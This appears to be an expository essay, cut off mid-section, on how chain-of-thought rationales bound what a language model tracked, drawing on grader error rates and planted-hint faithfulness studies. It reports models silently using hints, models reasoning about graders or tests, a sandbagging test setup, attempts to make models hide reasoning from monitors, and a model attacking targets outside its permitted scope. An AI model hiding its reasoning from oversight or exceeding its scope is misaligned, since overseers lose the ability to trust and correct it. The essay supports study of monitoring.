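# Chain-of-thought rationales as lower bounds on what a language model has tracked

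## From what a model registers to what a study reports

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read this text to find out what a model took into account, often by counting how many of the texts mention a particular thing, such as a hint in the question, an applicant's religion, or a suspicion that the situation is a test. For example, *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations*, a research note published by Apollo Research in March 2025, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to 33% of runs of one version of one test. Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, called this count a lower bound on the model's awareness, since a model can notice a test and write nothing about it.

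The percentage of cases in which a study reports that a model was aware of something depends on two steps. The model has to write the thing down, and then a reader, nowadays usually another language model, has to recognise it in the text. Both steps can miss real cases and add false ones. So although some awareness goes unwritten, the true figure isn't necessarily higher than the reported one.

### The text and its gaps

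A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, squares and adds the legs to get 169, takes the root to get 13, and sums the three sides to 30 cm. If the question also includes a false line claiming that the three sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step. Every step would still read like ordinary working, but none would mention the false line that decided the answer.

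Researchers first got chains of thought by instructing models to think step by step. Newer "reasoning models" learn to produce them in training. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning rewards these models for a good final answer and mostly does not score the text before it. That text can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat, which is why safety researchers want to read it.

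A chain of thought is still an incomplete record of what a model has registered. Korbak and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might think out loud. On hard problems it has to, because in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier problems a model only tends to think out loud, and that tendency can weaken. Noticing that a scenario looks staged, or that a question contains a hint, probably doesn't take a long calculation, so a model can often register the factors researchers most want to count without writing anything.

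The rate a study reports also depends on which text the researchers read. Many reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a separate visible answer, which often includes a short explanation. A "rationale" can be any written account of the reasons for an answer, but here it means the chain of thought unless a later explanation is specified. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared chains of thought with visible answers in open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that had been given misleading hints. A monitor that read only the visible answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither text acknowledged it. Two accurate studies of the same runs can therefore report very different rates if one reads the visible answers and the other reads the chains of thought.

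### Tracked, used, stated, flagged

A factor is any feature of the input or the situation that could bear on the answer. A model has *tracked* a factor if it registered the factor and carried it in its computation, whether or not it wrote the factor down. It has *used* the factor if tracking it changed the answer or action. It has *stated* the factor if the rationale expresses it in words a reader can recognise; many papers use "verbalized" instead. For example, evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than in real use, and Apollo Research (2026) calls this awareness "verbalized" when the model notes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test environment.

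In the triangle problem, a model that reads the false total but still works out the sum and answers 30 has tracked the hint without using it. A model could also copy 32 and not mention the hint it used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case in a set of health questions. Adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion.

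A model can also state a consideration without acting on it. The same document includes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. In a subset of runs that the institute considered more likely to draw out rule-breaking, Astra considered the permitted scope of its task in every chain of thought, but it still often attacked targets outside that scope. The count of these mentions is good evidence about what Astra tracked, but it would badly overstate how often the scope governed its actions.

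Tracking is hard to observe from outside, so many experiments measure use instead, by running the same question with and without the factor. But *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer given with a hint might have appeared without it too, and counts only answers that would not have occurred otherwise as caused by the hint. Suppose a model picks a certain answer in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% with one. Then the hint caused at least three quarters of the hinted runs that gave this answer, but we can't tell which ones. If a reader finds evidence of the hint's influence in 60% of all the hinted runs that gave this answer, the detection rate among those the hint caused could be anywhere from 47% to 80%, depending on how many of the detections are among them. More runs would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range.

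The *verbalization rate* is how often the rationale states a factor, as a share of the cases in which the model tracked or used it. The denominator can be either cases of tracking or cases of use, and studies of hints usually divide by cases of use. Apollo had no independent measure of how often Claude had noticed the test, so it divided by all runs, and its 33% is therefore not a verbalization rate.

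A grader, which is a language model or program, then labels each rationale as stating the factor or not. Sources also call it a judge, classifier, detector or monitor. Apollo Research gave its grader the whole transcript and asked it to reason about the contents and pull out any quotation that showed awareness of an evaluation before giving a verdict. The quotations made the verdicts easier for a person to check. A rationale that the grader labels as stating the factor is *flagged*, and most studies report the flagged share.

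A grader can go wrong in two directions, and three numbers describe how often:

- *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of rationales that do state the factor which the grader flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of rationales that do not state the factor which the grader leaves unflagged.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged rationales that do state the factor.

Sensitivity alone can't show that a grader is good, since a grader that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* is the source of a widely used set of tests of how much a reader can learn from a chain of thought. To account for this problem, it multiplies sensitivity (the true-positive rate) by the true-negative rate, so a grader that flags everything scores zero.

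Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on how common the statements are. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity will have lower precision on a collection where fewer rationales state the factor.

### Two steps from tracking to a percentage

Let *t* be the share of cases in which the model tracked the factor, and *v* the share of those in which it stated it. Let *f* be the rate at which a model states the factor in cases where it did not track it. That last one sounds odd, but a model can write "this may be a test" as a stock phrase, or toy with the idea and mean nothing by it. The stated rate *s* is then

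s = t·v + (1 − t)·f

The grader turns *s* into the flagged rate:

flagged rate = s·(sensitivity) + (1 − s)·(1 − specificity)

The left-hand product represents the genuine statements that the grader detected, and the right-hand product represents its false flags. This second step uses old algebra from medical screening, where tests have the same two kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra applies when the label is "states the factor".

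Suppose a model tracks a factor in 40% of cases, states it in half of those, and never states it when it hasn't tracked it, so *f* is zero. The stated rate is then 20%. If the grader has 80% sensitivity and perfect specificity, the study reports 16%, which is a correct but rather weak lower bound on the true rate of 40%.

Now suppose the model tracks the factor in only 2% of cases and the grader has a specificity of 95%, with everything else unchanged. The model states the factor in 1% of cases. The grader correctly flags 0.8% of all cases and wrongly flags another 4.95%, which is 5% of the 99% with no statement. The study therefore reports 5.75% as a lower bound on tracking, although this is nearly three times the true rate of tracking and almost six times the true rate of statements.

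The table compares these two cases with two others. In all four, half of the tracked cases produce a statement, there are no empty statements, and sensitivity is 80%.

| Tracked | Specificity | Stated | Flagged | Precision | Is the flagged rate a lower bound on tracking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 20% | 16% | 100% | Yes |
| 40% | 95% | 20% | 20% | 80% | Yes |
| 8% | 95% | 4% | 8% | 40% | Only just |
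| 2% | 95% | 1% | 5.75% | 14% | No |

With a specificity of 95% the flagged rate cannot fall below 5%, because a model that never mentions the factor at all would still collect false flags at that rate. The flagged rate is a valid lower bound for as long as the false flags number no more than the tracked cases that went missing, either because the model did not write them down or because the grader overlooked them. Setting the flagged rate equal to *t*, with *f* at zero, gives the break-even point:

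t = (1 − specificity) / (1 − v·(sensitivity + specificity − 1))

For the grader in the table, the break-even point is 0.05 / 0.625, or 8%. It is lower for a model that states less of what it tracks, but never lower than the false-flag rate, which is 5% here.

Lee and colleagues give a different threshold, for when the flagged rate exceeds the *stated* rate. For this grader it is 20%, as the second row shows. Between 8% and 20%, tracking can be well above the reported figure while statements are below it, so researchers have to decide whether they are bounding tracking or statements.

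### When the lower bound holds

A grader's false flags must be rare compared with the rate a study reports. A specificity of 99% is good enough for a reported rate of 33% but makes a reported rate of 1% meaningless. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) searched ordinary traffic for "metagaming", their word for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the model's work. They found it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. At the Codex rate, about ten conversations in 100,000 contain metagaming. A grader with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about another hundred, so its raw count would be about ten times too high. The published figures are more trustworthy than such a raw count because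 people read the flagged samples and counted only those they could confirm.

In its note, Apollo estimates that its grader has a false-positive rate below 1%, after checking it against a small number of human-labeled transcripts and looking over the flagged ones. That estimate applies to a different group of tests, in which the model had a chance to disable monitoring or copy itself to another server. The 33% comes from a "sandbagging" test, which checks whether a model underperforms on purpose. The researchers told Claude that they were measuring its ability in, for example, mathematics, gave it ten multiple-choice questions, and let it come across a document saying that too high a score would trigger the removal of its knowledge. In this setting the model knows from the start that it is being tested, so the grader had to detect whether it suspected that the exam was a cover for some other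 test. Apollo's first grader prompt produced many false positives on this task. Apollo wrote a new prompt for these transcripts but published no error rate for it.

This is a real gap, but it does not invalidate the result. Even if the new prompt had a specificity of only 90%, at least a quarter of the transcripts would still have contained a genuine mention. The same grader error that would make a measured rate of 2% uninformative lowers a rate of 33% only modestly. The episode does show that sensitivity and specificity describe a grader on a particular kind of text, so an error rate measured on one test cannot be assumed to hold on another.

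Even a perfect grader would still count empty statements. If *t* is 2%, and a model mentions a test in half of those cases and in 3% of the others, the stated rate is 3.9%, which is higher than *t* and therefore not a lower bound.

For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI searched the original chains of thought from its staff's past Codex coding tasks for evaluation awareness and found it in 0.76% of them. Unless a few of those tasks really were tests, this 0.76% consists of grader errors and of models that mistook real work for an exercise. Whether such a mistaken belief counts as tracking is debatable, since the model did register something and the belief may well affect what it does. But the figure is not a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because there was no test to recognise. In the same document, the UK AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models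 from other companies acted outside their permitted scope after writing that parts of a real environment were simulated. Nobody can tell from that statement alone whether the model believed it.

Sometimes a model may have no settled belief about whether it is being evaluated, but a grader must still label its chain of thought yes or no. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe models that use "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, or switch between stated beliefs within one chain of thought, which made it hard for the researchers to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

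The sample also has to represent the cases the claim is about. "Up to 33%" was Apollo's highest figure, from one version of one test, and it is a lower bound on awareness in that version. More recent rates differ widely between tests. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which used six scenarios designed to provoke deception or sabotage, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting reported and in 41.1% at the second-highest. The older GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at the second-highest setting. When OpenAI had Astra continue the historical coding tasks in a simulated workspace, the rate was 9.6%. The graders differed as well as the tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of either, but the 50.6% can't be assumed to hold for everyday coding.

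Readers can rarely check these conditions from what a paper reports. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) observes that researchers routinely use raw grader scores as estimates, without calibration or confidence intervals. If the grader's error rates are known, researchers can correct the scores statistically. Otherwise, a cautious option is to multiply the flagged rate by the grader's precision on a hand-checked sample, which keeps only the share that hand-checking confirms. In the 2% example, this gives 0.8%, which is again a lower bound, although it would still include empty statements.

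### Why "rarely mentioned" needs an upper bound

Many papers make the opposite kind of claim, reporting as their finding that models hardly ever mention a factor. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) ran six open-weight models on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and had a grader score 3,000 outputs from each model for stated awareness of being tested. The possible scores were 0 (none), 1 (weak or ambiguous signs), 2 (explicit awareness) and 3 (the model adapts its strategy). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and the paper concludes that explicit statements of awareness are rare on these prompts.

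A lower bound is no help to such a claim. That at least 6% of outputs mention a test is perfectly compatible with half of them doing so. The claim needs a ceiling on mentions, and the ceiling depends on what the grader misses. Since false flags can only add to the flagged rate, the stated rate can be no higher than

s ≤ flagged rate / sensitivity

The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 had the most flags of any model, with 6.1% of its outputs scoring above 0. If the grader catches 80% of genuine mentions, at most 7.6% of outputs contain one. If it catches only 20%, that ceiling rises to about 30%, and "rare" is no longer a fair word. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how many mentions the grader misses, even though such misses are harmless to a lower bound on tracking. False flags, which can invalidate that lower bound, only make the ceiling higher than necessary.

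The threshold for counting a sentence as a mention matters as much. Nearly all of Olmo's 6.1% were weak or ambiguous cases, and only 0.13% of its outputs scored 2 or 3. The rate can therefore change almost fiftyfold depending on how the grader classifies borderline sentences.

The grader probably missed some conversations. During the training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was judging it, and the researchers noticed only after extensive reading by hand. A grader looking for talk of tests and evaluations could overlook these words. Their confirmed rates of 0.01% and 0.03% are therefore more useful as minimums than as evidence of rarity, since reading the flagged samples removes false flags but doesn't find conversations the grader missed.

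A model that rarely mentions something may still track it often. Apollo ran its 2025 grader on several models without a reasoning stage, including GPT-4.5, and found mentions of being tested in 1% of transcripts or fewer. It declined to conclude that these models were unaware, since they might have noticed the test without saying so. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, which gives that possibility some support. If a model mentions the test in 5% of the runs where it notices it, a mention rate of 1% means that it noticed the test in a fifth of all runs.

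## Hints planted in exam questions

To estimate how far a count of mentions falls below the true number, researchers need the verbalization rate. Nobody knows this rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows which factors influenced the model. So researchers plant a factor themselves. They add a hint to an exam question, check whether the model's answer changes to the hinted option, and then look for the hint in the chain of thought.

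### The basic test

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question with four options and picks C, which is correct. The researchers ask again with one line added: a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model now picks A, they credit the hint, since nothing else in the prompt changed, and they keep the run. If it stays with C, or moves to B or D, they set the run aside. A grader then reads the chains of thought from the runs they kept:

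verbalization rate = switched runs that mention the hint / all switched runs

The hint normally points to a wrong answer, because a model that gives the right one may simply have known it.

The rate at which models mention hints is calculated only from cases where the hint changed the model's answer, which excludes many cases. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many of the models failed to mention the cue in those cases too. The rate for changed answers may therefore be a poor guide to how often models mention things they notice but don't act on, such as a suspicion that they are being tested.

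The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team planted the hint by reordering the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose a wrong answer that fit the pattern and then gave a detailed argument for it. Accuracy fell by up to 36% on a suite of tasks, but the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

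Nobody had stated that pattern, so it may have swayed the models in a way they couldn't easily report. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models trained to reason at length, and most of their hints stated the answer explicitly. Three of the six kinds of hint looked innocent: the opinion of a user or a professor, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, and a symbol marking the right option in a set of worked examples. The other three looked like leaks, which put the answer in the question's metadata, in the code of a grading function, or in a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the grader.

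According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A reader who counted only mentions would have missed about three in five of R1's cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) argues that such figures depend on the grader as well as the model, so they are better treated as rough magnitudes.

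### Switches that happen anyway

As Fu and colleagues warned, some of the answer switches would have happened without a hint, yet the basic test still counts it as an omission when the rationale in those runs doesn't mention the hint.

Variation in a model's answers between runs can have a large effect on the results. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined an earlier Anthropic version of the test, which gave the model clues to the *right* answer on questions it had first got wrong. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without clues. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included clues, the test would have attributed all 16 corrections to them.

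Chen and colleagues allowed for chance by assuming that accidental switches spread evenly over the options. Let *q* be the share of runs that move to the hinted option, *p* the share that move to some other new option, and *n* the number of options. Apart from the original answer and the hinted one, there are *n* − 2 options, so about *p*/(*n* − 2) of the runs should land on the hinted option by accident. The share of switches that the hint really caused is then

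1 − p / ((n − 2)·q)

and dividing the raw rate by this share gives the corrected one. With four options, suppose 40% of runs move to the hinted option and 8% move to the other two. About 4% would have reached the hinted option by chance, so the hint caused 90% of the switches, and a raw verbalization rate of 36% becomes 40%.

Models guess unevenly, ruling out implausible options and wavering between plausible ones. If the researchers place the hint at random among the options the model didn't choose, this unevenness roughly cancels out over many questions. It doesn't cancel out when the hint always points to the right answer, because models tend to choose that answer on a second attempt. Yes/no questions also have no third option from which to estimate how often models switch to the hinted answer by chance. Where the correction for chance falls short, models appear to conceal their use of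 hints more often than they do.

The wording of the hint matters too. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 60% of the time when it was an expert's opinion and 0% of the time when it was leaked grading code. METR found that such results were sensitive to how the clues were presented, for instance when it rewrote code as ordinary prose. The gap may therefore not show that the model was candid about one topic and concealed the other.

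### Why a model omits a hint it used

Some possible reasons involve training that rewards or punishes what a model writes. But omission doesn't need any such pressure.

The simplest explanation is that the model didn't need to write anything to use the clue. A language model produces each word-piece in one *forward pass*, a single run of the text so far through the network's layers, and one pass is enough to read a professor's opinion. METR checked this by showing models a clue and making them answer at once. On three of Anthropic's clues (the expert's opinion, the metadata and the grading code), every model it tested assigned at least 99% confidence to the clued answer. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* suggests that in such easy cases the same internal reasoning may produce both the rationale and the answer, without the rationale being a step toward the answer.

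Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put the answer in the metadata of 500 science questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, switched to the hinted option on 488 of them, and in 471 of those cases the grader found no mention of the hint. The researchers then replaced each of the 471 rationales with three dots, left the hint in place, and asked for the answer again. Only one answer changed, so the other 470 didn't depend on what the rationales argued.

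A related explanation is that mentioning the hint doesn't help the model answer. Writing down an intermediate result helps because later passes can build on it. "The professor said A" is not an intermediate result, and the model can look back at it in the prompt at any point. METR calls writing out such a clue an inefficient use of tokens. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people leave things out too, since a difficult decision can rest on more factors than anyone could list, and a person isn't aware of all of them.

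Models may also be unable to explain accurately how they reached an answer. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying digits.

A third explanation is that the rationale does affect the answer, but the hint biases many small choices within it, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion raised the frequency of the suggested answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the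 hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish the response 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the text into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. This suggests that the hint had biased the reasoning, but the researchers had selected texts that ended at the hinted answer, and any argument for an answer will tend to push a model towards it as more of the argument appears, whether or not a hint influenced it. There is better evidence of bias in all the chains of thought they collected, where the word "Wait", which these models usually use to signal reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the prompt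 contained a hint.

Barez and colleagues also describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a full derivation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

### Asking the same question many times

The experiments described so far sample one rationale for each hinted question. But models generate text partly at random, so another run might have produced a rationale that mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of what researchers call unfaithfulness is only this kind of incompleteness.

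They began with the usual test on three small open-weight models, using a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, or black squares marking the right option. With one rationale per question, roughly 80% or more of the switched cases omitted the hint in every combination of model, hint and dataset. Then they drew 128 samples per question and kept the *n* samples that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that a random handful of *k* contains at least one mention is

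faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* omit the hint. Averaged over questions, the score for Google's Gemma 3 4B under the professor hint came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. The two small Llama models stayed below 0.5, and under the other two hints more samples made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava consider two explanations for such a rise. Either the hint shapes the reasoning in every run and the model only sometimes writes it down, or the model is only occasionally faithful and the measure picks out the runs in which it is. They favour the first, partly because scores rise steadily with *k*, which they take to be inconsistent with faithfulness that occurs at random. But the formula guarantees this rise under either explanation, because if any sample mentions the hint, a larger set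 of samples is more likely to include a mention.

They also argue that random faithfulness should produce similar growth under every hint, apart from differences in base rates. Those differences are enough to explain the differences in growth. If each rationale mentions the hint with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 rationales is 1 − (1 − r)^16. The table applies this formula to the mention rates from the single-rationale test, averaging over the three datasets.

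| Model and hint | Mention rate, one rationale | Expected at *k* = 16 if mentions are random | Reported at *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, professor | 19% | 96% | Close to 90% |
| Llama 3 8B, professor | 4% | 41% | Below 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, professor | 2% | 29% | Below 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B, metadata | 0.6% | 10% | Little rise |

The match is rough, since the single rationales came from a setting without randomness and the repeated samples cover only questions with many switches. Still, random mentions at rates of 19% and 0.6% would produce the steep curve seen for one hint and the nearly flat curve seen for another. Both readings predict these curves, so faithful@k can't show which is correct.

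There is better evidence that the model used the hint in runs that didn't mention it, and this evidence doesn't depend on the curve. Every sample counted gave the hinted answer, which the model had not chosen without the hint. Some of these switches could be due to chance, which is a real concern for StrategyQA, one of the three datasets, because its questions are yes/no. The paper's abstract also attributes much of the omission to tight token limits, but the experiment can't support that because it sampled more rationales without making any of them longer.

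Sampling several rationales per question and counting the questions where at least one mentions the hint raises the lower bound on tracking, compared with checking a single rationale per question. A model processes the same prompt in the same way each time, and its runs diverge only once it starts choosing words. If one run in sixteen mentions the professor's opinion, the model had also registered that opinion before it began writing the other fifteen, whether or not they used it.

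False flags also accumulate. A grader with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag at least one of sixteen silent rationales about 15% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's grader was much worse, with only 36% of its flags correct on a hand-labelled sample.

### Rationales that carry an unmentioned hint

Zaman and Srivastava also asked how the hint affects the answer when the rationale doesn't mention it. It could act directly, with the model reading the hint again when it answers, or indirectly, by changing the rationale, which then changes the answer. Causal mediation analysis separates the two routes by pairing prompts with rationales generated from different prompts.

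Let *x* be the plain question and *c* the rationale the model wrote for it. Let *x_h* be the hinted question and *c_h* the rationale written under the hint, which omits it. Write P(prompt, rationale) for the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = P(x_h, c) − P(x, c)

indirect effect = P(x, c_h) − P(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, researchers add the hint to the question but keep the rationale generated without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the question but use the rationale generated with it.

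With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was stronger for Gemma on two datasets, while the indirect effect was stronger for Llama 3 8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger when the answer was in the metadata, and the indirect effect was larger with the black squares. The rationales also steered the model away from the other options, as well as toward the hinted one.

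A rationale that never mentions the hint can still transmit the hint's effect on the answer, so counting mentions misses some cases of influence that pass through the text. Zaman and Srivastava also conclude that these rationales aren't purely after-the-fact justifications, but their test supports this less strongly than it seems to. A model could settle on A as soon as it reads the hint and then write a persuasive case for A. Adding that case to the question without the hint would make A more likely, so the indirect effect would be positive even though the rationale played no part in the original decision.

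The results for Qwen 3 32B, a larger model trained to reason, don't follow the general pattern. Under the metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative on both datasets tested. This means that the rationale written with the hint present made the hinted answer *less* likely once the hint was removed. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that written reasoning may limit the hint's influence in such models. If so, the hint led the model to the hinted answer directly, despite the rationale, and a reader who followed the rationale might have predicted a different answer.

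Barez and colleagues grant that counting mentions can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. For a lower bound, the two camps disagree about less than their papers' titles suggest. Whether an omission is dishonest or merely incomplete, the reader doesn't see the hint and so undercounts what the model tracked.

### Hints that take work to read

If models omit hints because they can use them without writing anything down, then a hint that needs written work should be much harder to omit, because a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that the content of the text matters, since models that write a string of dots instead of a chain of thought don't get the same benefit unless specially trained to.

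For its study, METR collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers. To rule out guessing, it gave each model only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. An easy hint stated the answer, while a harder one might be a line of code that added 4,002 to the length of a Latin phrase. METR estimated how well each model could work out each hint without written reasoning. It classed a hint as requiring a chain of thought if the model assigned a probability of 1% or less to the right number when it had to answer immediately.

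It also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the rationale to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts a rationale that shows every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then later adds 7 to get 23. This rationale fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one, because a reader can follow the calculation even though the story about its origin is false.

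METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and the result was close to perfect by the relaxed standard. In 21,272 runs on clues that required a chain of thought, METR found three in which a model plausibly hid both the steps and the clue, and it wasn't sure about those. The models were not reliable by the strict standard, even on complex clues.

Part of this result was guaranteed. If a model can't decode a clue without writing out the steps but still gets the answer, the decoding must be somewhere in the text. It was nearly always in plain language, which wasn't guaranteed. Specialist prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning, and couldn't change the result on the hard clues. One of their prompts made a model reason as a caveman who gets his numbers by counting stars, but the arithmetic was still readable.

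Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time and kept working on the original mathematics problem. METR therefore used a prompt that called that problem unsolvable and presented the clue as the solvable one. This artificial set-up probably raised the rate at which the model mentioned the clue, because a model assigned the clue as its task would naturally work on it openly. METR acknowledges this possibility.

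Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, got a similar result without that kind of push. The study took an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models and repeated it on eleven models from six families. Simple hints gave the answer directly. Complex hints encoded it, for example as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted answer is C. With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted answer more often than it did with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points.

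Dhoot acknowledges that some models may have ignored the complex hints because decoding them took too much effort, so the drop in silent following doesn't necessarily mean that models were more candid. The grading also changed. For simple hints, the grader looked for a reference to the hint, but for complex ones it looked for the decoding, much like METR's relaxed standard.

Dhoot then measured how much each model needed written reasoning for a range of encodings, by comparing its accuracy with and without it. This need had little or no correlation with how often the model left the hint out of its reasoning. For every pairing of model and encoding, at most 30% of the runs that followed the hint left it out. So models often mention hints they could have used without written reasoning. This helps anyone counting mentions, but a model could lose the habit of mentioning hints more easily than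 it could lose the need to write out its reasoning.

### An easy hint in a hard exam

Some evidence suggests that the lower bound gets tighter as tasks get harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought from a small Gemma model, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. On school arithmetic, where the model normally scored 86.5%, the error reached the final answer in only 3.9% of cases. This rose to 22.3% on a general-knowledge test, where the model normally scored 74.8%, and to 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles, where it scored 57.9%. The kind of error differed between the datasets, but when Jia and Mu also used numerical errors on hard multi-step arithmetic, the figure was 64.5%. The harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on the written reasoning. The pattern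 was weaker in a small model trained specifically to reason.

But even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, that reasoning may not mention the hint. All of METR's problems were too hard for the models to solve, yet the models often failed to acknowledge the easy clues. Whether a model mentions a hint depends on how hard the hint is to use, not on how hard the question is. Counting mentions may even underestimate hint use most when a difficult question comes with an easy hint, since the hint helps the model answer and the model doesn't need to discuss it.

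Hard questions make it easier to infer from a chain of thought that a model used a clue. METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had used one. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that had, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial, because an answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the chain of thought contains no solution. It correctly classified 96.2% of the runs that had no clue, but those runs involved easier problems and different prompts, which may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, a grader that checks whether the reasoning could have produced the answer can find cases that a grader looking for mentions of the clue will miss.

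R1 mentioned Chen and colleagues' hints in 39% of the cases where it used them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25%. If a model states another factor at R1's rate, a mention rate of 10% means that the model used the factor in roughly 26% of cases. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, it means roughly 40%. When a factor takes several written steps to apply, the rate of use is closer to the mention rate, provided the grader counts the working as a statement. The gap narrows much less if the grader requires an explicit acknowledgement.

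The multiplier also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, which most of the models in Dhoot's study couldn't do. As models improve, they can easily use more factors without mentioning them, so a rate measured on an older model may give too small a correction for a newer one.

According to METR, some behaviour is simple enough that it may leave no trace in the chain of thought. Its examples include flattering a user, acting slightly differently under evaluation, and taking a job applicant's protected characteristics into account. A model can read a name on a résumé in a single pass, just as it can read a professor's opinion.

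## Hiring, loan and grading decisions with unstated causes

An experiment with planted hints can only measure factors researchers thought to plant. In a real hiring or lending decision, the detail that matters might be a name, a second language or the tone of a letter, and nobody knows in advance which. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such details. They call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts a model's decisions but the model's chains of thought rarely cite it as a reason. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

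The search covered seven models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models had to decide whether to interview a job candidate (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student to a university (1,500 synthetic applications).

### How the search works

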